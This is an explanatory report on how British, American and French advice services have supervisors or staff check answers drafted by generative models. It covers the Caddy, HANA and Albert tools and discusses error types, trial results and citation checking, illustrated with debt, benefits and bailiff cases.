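# Human checking of AI-drafted answers in legal, benefits and debt advice services

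## How advice services answer questions, and where a generative model comes in

Free advice services answer people's questions about their legal rights, most often about welfare benefits, debt, housing and employment. In Britain they range from national charities and telephone helplines to local centres with a few staff. The British sector supports an estimated 2.8 million people a year, according to AdviceUK (2025), the country's largest network of such services. In the United States, legal aid organisations and benefits programmes do much of the same work. Some services have begun to draft answers with generative models, which are software that composes text in reply to a prompt. A person then reads the draft and decides whether a client may rely on it.

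Clients deal with an adviser, who may be an employee or a volunteer (American sources often say "caseworker" or "navigator"). Most advisers have no formal qualification (only 27% had one in AdviceUK's 2025 survey of its members), so services rely heavily on supervisors, who are experienced staff who answer advisers' questions and are accountable for the quality of their advice.

### From a question to an answer

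Suppose a man in Leeds calls a debt helpline. A collection firm has written to demand £2,400 on a credit card he stopped paying years ago, and he wants to know whether he has to pay. Before she can answer, the adviser needs to know when he last paid, whether he has ever written to the lender about the debt, whether a court has already ruled on it, and whether any of his other letters are more urgent. For an eviction, she would ask about the type of tenancy and the date on the notice, and for a benefit, she would ask about the household, its income and its savings.

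The Money and Pensions Service (MaPS) is a public body and the largest funder of free debt advice in England. Its *Quality Assurance Customer Facing Assessment Guidance* (2024) lists what people who assess case files should look for in a good advice conversation. They check for evidence that the adviser explored emergencies, asked about deadlines, income, spending and assets, questioned whether the client owes each debt, and found out what the client or the creditor had already done. The adviser should then explain every suitable option, with its advantages and disadvantages, and make clear who does what next. Accuracy about the law is one of some two dozen entries. MaPS revised its standards in 2026, but the list is still a fair picture of the job, most of which is gathering information.

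The rule that applies to the man in Leeds is in the Limitation Act 1980. A lender in England and Wales generally has six years to sue on an ordinary credit debt, counting from when it could first have sued, and a payment or a signed written acknowledgement within that time restarts the six years. The adviser looks this up in a manual or on an advice website. If she is unsure whether an email he once sent counts as an acknowledgement, she asks her supervisor. The *Draft Specialist Quality Mark Guidance* (2022), written for legal aid providers, has separate headings for systems of supervision, the limits of an individual's competence and access to reference materials, all of which come up in this case. She then explains his options, which might be to dispute the debt, offer instalments or consider a form of insolvency, and he chooses.

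### Information and advice

Advice applies the rules to one person's circumstances and usually ends in a recommendation, whereas the accuracy of general information doesn't depend on who asks. The Welsh Government's *Developing Quality Standards for Information & Advice Providers in Wales* (2015) reflects this difference by defining advice services as those that diagnose the client's legal problem.

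An adviser gives information by stating the general rule that nobody with savings above £16,000 can get Universal Credit, the main British means-tested benefit for people of working age. Suppose a woman with £17,000 in the bank asks whether she can claim. The adviser finds out that £3,000 of it is back pay of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and that it arrived last month. Back pay of that kind does not count as savings for a year, so the adviser gives advice by telling her that she has £14,000 for this purpose and should claim now. If she had read only the general rule, she would probably have given up, even though the rule was correct.

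Some services deliberately keep information separate from advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, examined MaPS's money guidance line as part of a statutory review. Its *Findings and Recommendations from a Review into the appropriateness of the Standards* (2024) explains that staff on the line may pass on only what is on MaPS's own website, and that MaPS trains them not to make recommendations, which would be a regulated activity. A generative model has no such limit unless someone builds one in. If an adviser types in the details of a case, the model will reply in the form of advice, even if those details leave out the fact that decides the case.

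### The checks that services already have

Supervision during the session is the only older check that happens before the client acts. The later checks are file review, in which a supervisor or colleague reads the record of a finished case, and external audit, in which an outsider examines the organisation.

The best-known audit in England and Wales is for the Advice Quality Standard, which belongs to the Advice Services Alliance, an umbrella body. About 700 local services, including 300 local Citizens Advice offices, held the standard when the Alliance launched its second version, according to Legal Action Group's *Advice quality standard v2 launched*. Holders have to show that they are accessible and well managed and that their staff have the skills their clients need, according to *New advice quality standard website launched*, a notice on the advisers' site rightsnet. Under the timetable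 in a later notice, *Changes to audit cycle and pricing of Advice Quality Standard*, services have a desktop audit, an initial audit within 60 days of passing it, and then a monitoring audit every 24 months. The scheme also requires independent file reviews, which The Legal Education Foundation's *Scoping Study for On Line Peer Review Platform* (2017) described as often very difficult for small centres to arrange.

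An organisation can pass all these checks and still give a wrong answer. For legal aid, *The Specialist Quality Mark Standard* (2017) lists supervision and file review among its key requirements but acknowledges that they are proxies, "not direct measures of quality".

MaPS comes closer to checking the advice itself. Each month the charities and firms it funds pick some finished debt cases and score them against about 25 standards. They send the files, without their scores, to an independent assessor, who marks them afresh. MaPS (2025) still described monthly reviews by both parties. The FCA had details of how the scheme ran from February to September 2023. Assessors marked 977 files and found two cases in which poor advice had cost the client money. The samples MaPS required came to less than 1% of completed cases. The average score was around 82%, against a target of 80% that was due to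 rise to 85% by 2025.

The FCA understandably thought that number looked low, since the providers chose their own files and MaPS counted only actual financial loss or harm as detriment. The lesser category of "impact", for failures that affected the client without costing them money, accounted for 3.89% of 23,600 marks on ordinary debt advice. That is about 918 marks across 944 files, or nearly one a file, although a single mistake may fail more than one standard. MaPS also gave every standard the same weight. An adviser who got the law wrong and did everything else right could in principle score 24 out of 25, or 96%, the same as one whose only failure was not mentioning an online budgeting tool. The markers also did not always agree about what counted as a failure. Providers appealed against 474 marks, and MaPS upheld 70 of the first 375 appeals wholly or in part.

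New standards came into force on 1 April 2026 (Portus, 2026, *The new MaPS Standards*), and MaPS has adopted a new definition of detriment. But MaPS has not yet introduced random selection of files. It told providers in its *Customer Experience and Quality April 2026 Update* (2026) that more exploratory work had to come first. So a service that adopts a drafting tool usually cannot say how often its advisers were wrong beforehand, and it has no firm baseline for judging the tool.

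### Why services are interested

Advice services are drawn to generative models mainly because they have too few advisers. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), published in September, draws on a spring survey of the network's members. Of the 188 organisations that replied, 89% reported higher demand than in 2024 and 95% reported more complex casework. In the past year, 51% had turned clients away because they lacked capacity, and just over 70% had staff working unpaid hours. Money is also short. Among respondents, 35% had cancelled planned recruitment and 30% had made redundancies.

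These figures come from a body campaigning for funding, and only 28% of its members responded. But evidence from clients is consistent with them. In July 2026, AdviceUK commissioned a poll of 3,014 UK adults, weighted to be representative. Among those who had sought free, independent advice, 31% had at least one problem for which they could not get help, were still waiting, or had waited more than a month. The most common barriers were long waiting lists (23%), online-only services (20%) and phone lines they could not get through on (19%).

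Many people already use AI for advice, while advice services are still deciding what to do about it. In the same poll, 35% had used a tool such as ChatGPT for help with a money, benefits, housing or legal problem, and another 35% were open to it. Use was highest among 25 to 34-year-olds, at 57%, and was 11% among people aged 65 and over. People seem to have limited trust in these tools. Although 55% thought AI could give useful advice on such matters, 74% would worry about getting wrong or misleading advice from it. When AdviceUK asked which they would follow if an AI tool contradicted an advice service, 47% chose the service, 12% chose the tool and 41% chose neither.

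In the poll, 81% agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems, and 77% agreed that it can help services support more people but should not be the only source of advice. The second statement is fairly close to an arrangement in which a model drafts answers and a person approves them, but agreement with it does not show whether respondents had a view on how carefully that person should check.

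AdviceUK expects AI to free advisers' time by taking over routine administration, but warns that small organisations often cannot afford the tools, training and safeguards. Using AI to draft the answer itself is a bigger step. One argument for it is that people whom a service turns away may ask a chatbot the same question, with nobody to check the reply. On that view, a drafting tool only has to be better than having no adviser, rather than better than a good adviser. The argument against it is that poor advice could damage a service's reputation. Two Citizens Advice staff members, Barrett and Beaumont, write in *AI in advice and advocacy* that the charity's biggest question is how to use AI responsibly where poor advice can have significant consequences.

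### How a model drafts an answer

A language model is a large statistical program trained to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its training text included a good deal of law, which it can often reproduce correctly. But training does not produce a table of rules, with dates and territories, that the model could look up. It writes about real and imaginary rules by the same process, and the sentences read equally well.

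Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. Software first finds relevant passages, and the model then writes its answer from them. Caddy, an assistant that began in the Citizens Advice network, works in this way. In a typical system the steps are these:

1. The service fixes an approved source list, for instance its own manual and the government's website.
2. Software cuts those pages into passages of a few paragraphs and turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
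3. When an adviser types a question, the software turns that into numbers too and measures how close it lies to each passage. A common measure is the cosine similarity, q·p / (|q||p|), where q is the list for the question and p the list for the passage. It is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.
4. The closest few passages go to the model together with the question and an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them.
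5. The model composes the draft word by word, as before, but now with the relevant text in its prompt.

The main advantage is that the service can update the law in the system by editing a page, without retraining the model. The weakness is in the third step, because the passages closest in subject to a question are not always the legally relevant ones. A question about an old credit card may bring up the page on time limits but miss the page on court judgments, which uses different words. Some newer systems let the model run several searches in turn, which helps if it searches for the right thing. A model can still fill a gap with something from its training, even when it is told to use only the passages.

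### How drafts go wrong

The man in Leeds and his credit card will serve for most of the ways in which a draft can be wrong.

- An invented rule. The draft states that a lender loses its right to sue unless it registers the debt with a court every year. No such rule exists.
- An outdated rule. The draft suggests a debt relief order, a form of insolvency for people with low incomes and few assets, and mentions a £90 fee. The government abolished the fee in April 2024, but plenty of older text still includes it.
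- The rule of another country or state. The draft gives the time limit as five years, which is the Scottish period. In the United States the limit differs from state to state, so a draft can be right in one state and wrong across the border.
- An omitted exception. The draft gives six years, correctly, and leaves out that a payment or a signed acknowledgement starts the period again.
- A correct rule applied to facts that nobody asked about. The draft explains the six years and the exceptions without a fault and concludes that the lender is too late. But the lender won a court judgment four years ago, and the papers went to the man's old address. The time limit for suing no longer helps him.

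Retrieval from a well-kept source list should make invented and outdated rules rarer. It can also keep out foreign law if the list covers only one jurisdiction, though the British government's website has guidance for more than one nation. Retrieval does less about omitted exceptions, because every sentence in a draft that omits one may be true. It does nothing about the missing court judgment. That draft agrees with the page it cites, so a supervisor will find the mistake only by asking what the adviser asked the client.

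## Supervisor sign-off before an answer is used

Sign-off is a named person's approval of one particular draft answer, and nobody may use the draft until that person approves it. Each draft needs its own sign-off, so a manager who buys a drafting tool has not approved the answers it will produce. The approver has to be identifiable so that the service can go back to her if the answer turns out to be wrong. The obvious approver is a supervisor, who would have answered the adviser's question herself before the tool existed.

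Under self-approval, the adviser who asked the question also approves the draft. She has spoken to the client and can ask follow-up questions, but she turned to the tool because she was unsure of the law. A supervisor knows the law better but has to rely on what the adviser typed. In the Leeds case, the adviser may approve the draft because she does not know that a court judgment matters, and a supervisor may approve it because she assumes the adviser has asked the client about one.

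File review comes too late to count as sign-off. It may reveal that a tool keeps making the same mistake, which the service can then correct for later clients. But by then, a client wrongly told to ignore a court claim may have a judgment against them.

Services can also test a tool before launch by asking it questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. The UK government's Incubator for AI (i.AI), which builds software for public services, says in *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) that it tests the accuracy of a tool's output at the earliest stage of development, then interviews or surveys users, and later aims to run randomised trials. A supervisor can learn from a good test result roughly how often the tool is right, but not whether the draft on her screen is wrong. i.AI also changes its tools constantly, so the version it tested may not be the one in use. It suggests freezing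 a copy of the tool for the evaluation.

### Who checks, and what the client sees

Tools differ in who approves the draft, when, and whether the client ever sees the model's own words. Caddy sends every draft to a supervisor. HANA, which a law clinic built for a legal aid organisation in New York, relies mainly on the paralegal who takes the call. The French state tried out an assistant called Albert with counter staff. Published descriptions suggest that the staff decided for themselves what to do with a draft.

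| Tool | Who decides on the draft | When | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy | A supervisor, every time | Before the adviser sees it | The adviser's explanation |
| HANA | The paralegal, who consults a supervising attorney on listed issues | During the call | The paralegal's explanation and, for some callers, an email drafted by the model |
| Albert | The member of staff at the counter | While helping the client | That person's answer |

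How mistakes are noticed depends partly on whether the client sees the model's words. An adviser who has to explain an answer aloud may notice that part of it does not fit the client's situation, and the client can interrupt her. In a letter or email, a mistake that the checker missed reaches the client exactly as the model wrote it, but the client can show the message to someone else, and a file reviewer can later see exactly what he was told. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, has worked on letters of this kind. Joseph's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes using a model to personalise the letters that confirm the advice a client has received.

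### Caddy, from question to answer

Caddy started in one part of the Citizens Advice network, Citizens Advice Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford (CASORT). Stuart Pearson, who led the work there, gave its history in *Building Caddy*, his answers to questions from Scottish charities, which the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO) published in March 2025. His team built and deployed a prototype in about four weeks. A sturdier version took roughly 12 months, largely because people were working on it in their own time and could manage only about two days a week. i.AI, then part of the Cabinet Office, helped turn the prototype into something other organisations could use. The work started with two centres in Greater Manchester, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*.

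Before Caddy, a trainee with a difficult case would message a supervisor, who identified the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand rose, supervisors received more of these messages than they could answer promptly, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, based on a talk by Pearson. With Caddy, supervisors still handle every question, but they check Caddy's answer instead of writing their own.

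Suppose the adviser who takes the call from the man in Leeds has Caddy. In the chat program she already uses at work, she types what he has told her about the credit card and asks whether he has to pay. Caddy sorts the question by subject so that it can handle a debt question differently from, say, a housing one. It then searches its approved sources, which in the pilot were GOV.UK (the British government's website) and AdviserNet (Citizens Advice's guidance for advisers). The language model (Anthropic's Claude, as of March 2025) then writes a draft with links to the pages.

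The draft then goes to a supervisor before the adviser can see it. *Introducing Caddy*, the project's documentation, says the supervisor can either approve or reject the draft. Stanford Law School describes a thumbs-up button, a thumbs-down button and a box for edits. In the Leeds case, a supervisor who finds the six-year rule and its exceptions correctly stated could approve the draft and write in the box, "Ask him to check for a court judgment." With only the two buttons, she would have to either approve or reject an answer that is correct but incomplete.

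If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it along with anything the supervisor has added. If she rejects it, the adviser sees only her comments, much like the old arrangement of asking a supervisor by chat. The software holds the draft back until the supervisor has acted, so an adviser in a hurry cannot skip the check. But anyone with a supervisor's permissions can make a colleague a supervisor by typing a command, and the software does not check whether that colleague is fit for the role. The service itself has to make sure that only experienced staff are made supervisors.

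The adviser explains the approved answer to the client, and can reword it and fit it to the client's circumstances. Nobody signs off this explanation, so the supervisor's approval of the text cannot prevent the adviser from leaving out an exception.

The client may also not know that AI was used. Citizens Advice's published principles for Caddy are that clients always speak to a human, that a supervisor reviews every response, that the tool uses only trusted sources, and that advisers know when they are using AI-generated information. None of them covers telling the client about the AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Sky News, in a report reposted by Newsio, that callers "won't know" the person helping them was using AI. He meant this as a point in Caddy's favour, because the conversation would still feel like one with a person. Citizens Advice did consult the public about Caddy,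 through an advisory panel that Manchester Metropolitan University had recruited and taught about AI. The panel commented on the tool's risks, ethics and features.

Someone at the Scottish session asked Pearson whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and whether the money would be better spent on training. He said that training is essential but the supervisor is a crucial safeguard where accuracy matters most. The team planned some automation in future for answers that were consistently correct. He also gave a regulatory reason for having a supervisor. Organisations that give immigration advice in Britain need official accreditation, and he argued that Caddy fits within it because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates every response, so the tool never advises anyone directly.

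### What the Caddy trial found

i.AI evaluated Caddy in a randomised controlled trial, which compares people who have a tool with a control group who do not, and leaves it to chance who is in which group. The government's summary of the project, *Caddy*, gives these initial results:

- 80% of Caddy's responses were good enough to pass directly to advisers without revision.
- Generating a response, checking it and returning it to the adviser took about four minutes.
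- Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in the advice they gave.
- They were also 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' issues.

The results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, which quotes i.AI's head of AI capability, Andreas Varotsis. If each call produced exactly one draft, supervisors declined to pass about 200 drafts unchanged. The article also words the last result differently, reporting that advisers with Caddy were more likely to say they could resolve the client's issue. That is a weaker finding, because an adviser at the end of a call does not know whether the creditor will back down or the benefit claim will succeed.

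The result on confidence is hard to interpret. A supervisor had approved every answer the advisers with Caddy gave, so their confidence is unsurprising, and they would have felt just as confident about a wrong answer that the supervisor had approved. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of having a supervisor approve a written answer every time, because the advisers with Caddy had both.

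The published ratios also don't include a starting level. Since no group can exceed 100%, a doubling implies that at most half of the advisers in the control group reported confidence, and the other ratio implies that at most two thirds of them reported resolving the issue. Within those limits, confidence might have risen from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%.

A full evaluation report would settle most of this, but i.AI does not appear to have published one. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* links to an evaluation report for another of its tools, Consult, but refers readers only to "some details" of Caddy's evaluation. It is therefore unclear how many advisers were in each group, whether i.AI allocated individuals or whole teams, how many drafts supervisors judged, and how wide the margins of error are. i.AI mentions that in some of its evaluations, people in the control group borrowed laptops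 from colleagues who had the tool. In an advice centre, an adviser without Caddy could ask a colleague who had it, which would make Caddy look less useful than it was.

Accounts differ on where the trial took place and how long it lasted. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices and gives the 80% as its result. Sky News describes a trial lasting months among the teams in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford. The government's summary lists the trial results and the extension to six offices as separate items, so the trial and the extension may have been separate exercises.

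The figures for time saved do not agree either.

| Source | What it timed | Before | With Caddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Caddy* | Generating, checking and returning an answer | No figure, only "human research and typing" | About 4 minutes |
| Stanford Law School | Response time | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Sky News, via Newsio | Average length of a phone call | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |

A drop from ten minutes to four is 60%, but Stanford Law School calls it 50%, which is the drop Sky News reported for calls. Somebody may have mixed up the two measures. It is also hard to see how both the wait for an answer and the average call could be four minutes. If a client stays on the line while Caddy drafts an answer and a supervisor checks it, the wait alone takes four minutes, and the adviser still has to hear the problem and explain the answer. An average call of four minutes is possible only if many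 calls involved no question to Caddy, or if advisers rang clients back. Ten minutes is the more believable baseline for getting an answer, though nobody has published how it was measured.

It is also unclear whether the four-minute figure includes drafts that supervisors rejected. If it does not, and advisers whose drafts are rejected then wait the old ten minutes for a supervisor's own answer, those questions would take 14 minutes. The other four fifths would take four minutes, so the average would be six minutes, a saving of 40% rather than 60%.

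### Why some drafts were not good enough

Stanford Law School's account gives two reasons for the weaker drafts. The first is that Caddy could search only two websites, which were high quality but did not cover everything, especially in specialised welfare and debt cases. The team was considering adding more sources, which should help, but someone would have to monitor each one, and the search would have more chances to pick the wrong page.

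The other reason is that advisers sometimes typed vague or incomplete questions. "Can they still chase him for an old credit card?" leaves out when he last paid and whether there is a judgment, and a model with no way to get those details will answer in general terms. The team proposed training advisers to write questions and adding follow-up questions to Caddy. The follow-up questions look more valuable, because an adviser who doesn't know that a judgment matters won't mention it, even if she is good at writing prompts.

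Nobody has published how many of the rejected drafts each cause accounts for. An experienced supervisor will notice when the sources do not cover a subject, because the draft tends to be thin or off the point. A draft that lacks a fact the adviser never typed, like the court judgment in Leeds, is probably harder to spot because it may look faultless. Some of these drafts are probably among the 80% that passed. Stanford Law School treats that figure as the share of answers that were correct, but it only shows the share that supervisors approved.

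Some advisers complained that they had to wait for a supervisor even when the risk was low. The team began to consider letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves.

### What became of Caddy

In early 2025, Pearson expected a national roll-out across Citizens Advice that year, and Varotsis said i.AI would start pilots in a range of government departments within weeks. The team also wanted to find gaps in advisers' knowledge from the record of their questions, and to create virtual clients for trainees to practise on.

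It is not clear how much of this happened. A July 2026 copy of the government's summary, *Caddy*, still lists six local offices and "plans for further expansion". Nobody seems to have publicly announced a national roll-out, and the departments do not seem to have published any results. The web page is old, so it is weak evidence, and Citizens Advice may well be using Caddy more widely without having said so. Other organisations may be using it too, since the code is open source.

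Lack of funding may be part of the explanation. Pearson told the Scottish charities that the project had received no direct funding and would need a more robust arrangement once it moved from pilot to production. The tool also depends on having enough supervisors in every office that adopts it, and a shortage of supervisors was the reason for building it.

### HANA, where the paralegal decides

The Legal Aid Society, a large provider of free legal services in New York City, runs a helpline for tenants who face eviction and have no lawyer to represent them fully. Johnson (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence with a Human Touch*, describes the tool that his clinic at Columbia Law School built for it. The helpline has 15 paralegals and three supervising attorneys, who took about 17,000 calls in a year. The paralegals had a 180-page manual and could consult the attorneys by chat. Calls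 lasted more than 45 minutes on average, so they were very different conversations from the eight-minute calls in the Sky News report on Caddy.

HANA (the Housing Access Navigator Assistant) is a customised version of ChatGPT-4o, set up to draw only on material that the society's housing experts have written or approved. The paralegal describes the caller's problem in general terms, without names or other identifying details. HANA returns a list of the legal issues, applied to the facts she has given, then a summary of the advice in under 100 words, with links to guides she can send to the caller. She is told on the home page to use her own judgement about the response before she advises anyone, so for most questions she approves the answer herself.

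Paralegals must consult a supervising attorney before giving advice only on certain issues, which the society's experts have listed. HANA can search this list and is instructed to check each question against it and display a warning in bold if there is a match. In Johnson's example, a caller with rent arrears may have the right to take over a tenancy. The paralegal's question also mentioned a disability, which is on the list, so the warning appeared.

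This saves supervisors a great deal of time. If the three attorneys had to approve one draft for each of the 17,000 calls, each would have about 23 a day to check. But the same model writes the draft and applies the list, so if it overlooks the disability, the draft will not deal with it and the warning will not appear. The same happens if the caller never mentions a disability and the paralegal does not ask. A paralegal who knows the list by heart can still catch the omission, but she does so without help from the warning. Caddy's rule that a supervisor sees everything avoids this problem, because the draft reaches the supervisor even if the model and the paralegal both miss the disability.

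HANA does have an advantage when facts come out late in a call. Johnson gives the example of a tenant who asks whether her landlord can evict her for keeping a dog. HANA correctly sets out the city's general law on pets and its exceptions. The paralegal then learns that the tenant lives in public housing, where tenants may have one small dog, under 25 pounds, if the breed is allowed and they register it. She asks HANA about the rules for public housing and gets the more specific answer without having to retype the whole story. A supervisor who had approved the first answer in isolation would have approved an accurate account of a rule that was wrong for the tenant's case. The paralegal is better placed to catch this mistake because she is talking to the tenant.

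Once the paralegal is satisfied with the advice, she can have HANA draft an email summarising it in the caller's preferred language. A team member who speaks that language reads the translation before it goes out. In the roll-out so far, 32% of callers have received such an email, and the society wants to reach 85%. So more tenants will be reading sentences that the model wrote and a paralegal approved. Johnson reasonably considers having a written summary better than relying on memory of a stressful phone call.

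Two further checks apply to the tool as a whole. The society's housing experts review its accuracy every week. During development, the team also tested it with questions outside its knowledge, such as what to do after stepping on a rusty nail, and questions with a false premise, such as how a tenant can evict her landlord. Both checks are worthwhile, and the weekly review could reveal a mistake that paralegals keep passing. But neither is sign-off, because neither checks each answer before a paralegal gives it.

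Paralegals had used HANA to help more than 1,200 callers by the time Johnson wrote the essay. During testing, it cut the average length of calls by about 30%, which would save 13 or 14 minutes on a 45-minute call. The essay gives no figures for how accurate the drafts were, how often paralegals changed or rejected them, or how often the warning appeared when it should have. It also doesn't mention a control group, so some of the saving could have come from the attention that a new project brings to a helpline. Johnson led the clinic that built HANA. He writes that it is easy to become uncritical of tools one has built, and that this is why the team kept trying to make HANA fail.

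The Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity that funds anti-poverty work, awarded the society $1.1 million for HANA in April 2025. The society has since adapted the design for its benefits helpline, and a legal office in upstate New York is using it for pupils who face suspension or expulsion.

### Albert at the French counters

France Services is a network of public centres where staff help people with everyday administrative procedures. Albert was the French state's attempt to give those staff a drafting tool. The state's digital directorate, DINUM, announced that Albert would give personalised answers with transparent sources to staff who volunteered to try it.

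Like Caddy, Albert searched documents that the state considered reliable and proposed a written answer with its sources, according to Génération-NT's *Albert*. The published accounts don't mention that a supervisor had to approve the answer first. Staff in 48 centres took part, and the government hoped to extend the tool widely from 2025. DINUM listed it among its AI products in a review of 2024 that described projects moving from experiment to practical use.

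In January 2026 DINUM confirmed that it would not extend Albert to the France Services network in its current form. Trade unions had reported wrong answers and recurring technical faults. KultureGeek's *Albert, l’IA de l’État français, ne sera pas généralisée après des ratés* reported that DINUM said it was preparing a replacement designed for the centres, and that Albert had used only a "minimal" part of an annual AI budget of €1.2 million. Other projects under the Albert name continued, including a general assistant for civil servants.

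No error rate, approval rate or time saving for the France Services trial seems to be public. The satisfaction figures in DINUM's original announcement (70% of staff had a positive view and 74% of users were satisfied with the answer) are for a different tool that it was trying at the time. The available information about Albert's mistakes comes from the unions, which had reason to be critical of a tool that might affect their members' jobs. Still, DINUM decided against extending it, and probably would not have done so if the complaints had been baseless.

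Albert's faults were in the software and the answers themselves, and a supervisor would have had the same poor drafts to deal with. The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Albert failed because no supervisor checked its drafts. Staff evidently recognised some of the wrong answers, or the unions could not have reported them, but it is unknown whether they recognised most of them. A supervisor might have caught more, but people would have had to wait at the counter for a tool that was already unreliable.

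In June 2026 David Amiel, the minister responsible for the civil service, proposed a new trial in some France Services centres from the autumn, this time of a generative tool to help staff who answer the public's questions by phone. Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, called it a second chance after Albert's failure. Amiel intended to negotiate with the unions beforehand, and the union leader Luc Farré said any agreement would have to guarantee that humans come first throughout the process.

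## Citing sources so that a reviewer can check the answer

A supervisor who receives a draft without sources can approve it from memory or look up the rule herself, which may take nearly as long as answering the adviser from scratch. If the draft has citations, she can open the cited passage and check whether it contains the rule the draft relies on and whether that rule applies to this client.

Confirming that a cited page supports a statement takes much less expertise than judging whether the statement applies to the client's case. A trainee can confirm that a page gives six years as the time limit for suing on a credit card debt. She may not know that a court judgment would make that limit irrelevant, and she won't learn this from the citation. Citations therefore help less experienced people check drafts, but mostly with confirming what the source says.

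### Five properties of a citation

A citation can be good in some ways and bad in others, so it helps to separate five properties.

1. **The source exists.** A model writing from memory can produce a convincing title or web address for a page that nobody ever published.
2. **The source is current and authoritative.** It should give the law as it stands today in the place where the client lives, and it should come from a body that the service has reason to trust.
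3. **The source supports the statement.** This is citation support in the strict sense. A page that gives the fee for a debt relief order does not support a sentence about who qualifies for one.
4. **Every material statement has a source.** A statement is material if the client might act differently were it false. A draft may have a link after the general rule and none after the sentence that applies it to the client.
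5. **The model actually drew on the passage.** It may have written the sentence from its training and then attached a passage on the same subject.

Public discussion of AI and the law has mostly been about whether cited sources exist, because lawyers keep filing court documents that cite imaginary cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that citing a nonexistent source is only the simplest failure. It argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority justifies it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and before the relevant court or body. A real, accurately quoted source can fail any of these conditions.

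The fifth property matters when the law changes, even if the passage supports the sentence now. Suppose a service updates its page on debt relief orders to remove the £90 fee. A model that drew on the page will stop mentioning the fee, but one that relied on its training may keep giving the old figure and link to the corrected page beside it. A reviewer cannot tell the two apart from a single draft, but the service can test for the problem by putting an invented figure into a private copy of the page and checking whether the answer changes.

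A draft can have all five properties and still be wrong because it omits an exception, such as the effect of a signed acknowledgement on the six-year rule. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), a paper on summaries of witnesses' sworn evidence, treats omissions and unsupported claims as separate problems and tries to draw checkers' attention to both. To catch omissions in an advice service, the reviewer has to read the part of the cited page that the draft did not use.

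### What an approved source list can and cannot do

An approved source list largely ensures the first property. If the software can link only to pages on the list, every link leads to a real page that someone at the service chose. The list also helps with the second, since it can exclude old forum posts, commercial debt firms and foreign governments. Supervisors can also get to know the sources well if the list is short, like the two websites in Caddy's pilot.

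Pages on the list still go out of date, and at different times. Even the government's legislation website carries a warning, on its page for the Debt Arrangement and Attachment (Scotland) Act 2002, that revised legislation on the site may not be fully up to date.

Gaps in the list are harder to notice. In a simple system, the search step passes on the closest few passages even when none of them contains the answer. Developers can set a minimum score for passages or instruct the model to reply that it has no answer. Both measures work fairly well when a question is unrelated to the list, but less well when the list covers a closely related rule, because the passage on that rule will score highly and the model may base its answer on it. The supervisor then sees a confidently worded draft with a genuine citation, and nothing on her screen indicates that the right page was missing.

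### Bailiffs, council tax and a client in Scotland

Suppose a woman who owes council tax, the local tax on homes, rings a helpline that serves the whole of Britain. She has had a letter saying officers will visit next week, and she wants to know whether they can break in. The adviser types, "Can bailiffs force entry for council tax arrears? She hasn't signed anything."

The draft has two sentences. The first is that bailiffs cannot force their way into a home for council tax arrears unless they already have a controlled goods agreement, under which a debtor keeps her belongings while she pays off the debt. It links to a guide by the debt charity StepChange, which gives the same rule. The second sentence, which has no link, is that the client has signed no agreement, so she can keep the door locked and the bailiffs will have to leave.

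The rule in the draft is correct for England. The legislation, under the heading *General powers to use reasonable force*, allows bailiffs to force entry only in listed situations, and it applies only to England and Wales. National Debtline, another debt advice service, gives magistrates' court fines as an example of a debt for which bailiffs can use force on a first visit, but council tax is not one of these debts.

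The client lives in Dundee, where the law is different. Scotland has sheriff officers instead of bailiffs. The council gets a summary warrant from the court, and she then receives a charge for payment, a formal demand that expires after 14 days. If she still hasn't paid, the options include taking money from her wages or bank account, making her bankrupt, and removing belongings from her home to sell, according to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG).

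Under section 46 of the 2002 Act, officers may take belongings from a home only with an exceptional attachment order. The council has to apply for the order to a sheriff (a judge in Scotland). According to the official notes to the Act, the court considers each case on its own merits. The sheriff has to find that the circumstances are exceptional. Among the other conditions in the Act, the order must be reasonable, and the client's non-essential belongings must be worth enough to cover the expenses plus £100.

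If the sheriff makes the order, officers may force a door, break a lock or break a window to get in, according to mygov.scot, the Scottish government's public information site. They have to give at least four days' notice, and StepChange's guidance for Scotland describes forced entry as rare. According to CPAG's *Exceptional attachment*, they cannot take anything if nobody is in, or if the only person there is under 16.

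So sheriff officers can break in to take her belongings only if they have an exceptional attachment order. The letter about next week's visit may be the notice that follows such an order. If it is, the draft would be wrong about the one thing she asked, and she would have a few days left to act. If she followed the draft and tried to keep the officers out, she could also be charged with breach of the peace.

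| Property | Does the draft have it? |
|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes. The link opens a real StepChange guide. |
| It is current and authoritative | For England, but not for a client in Dundee. |
| It supports the statement | Yes, for the first sentence. |
| Every material statement has a source | No. The advice to keep the door locked has none. |
| The model drew on the passage | Probably, because the wording is close, but the supervisor cannot tell. |

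A supervisor could easily approve this draft, because it matches StepChange's short passage on forced entry almost word for word and that passage does not mention England. A reference to summary warrants in Scotland appears just above the passage, and the section on prison just below it opens with an explanation that the answer depends on where you live. A supervisor may notice these clues if she opens the whole page, but she will not see them if the tool shows her only the quoted passage.

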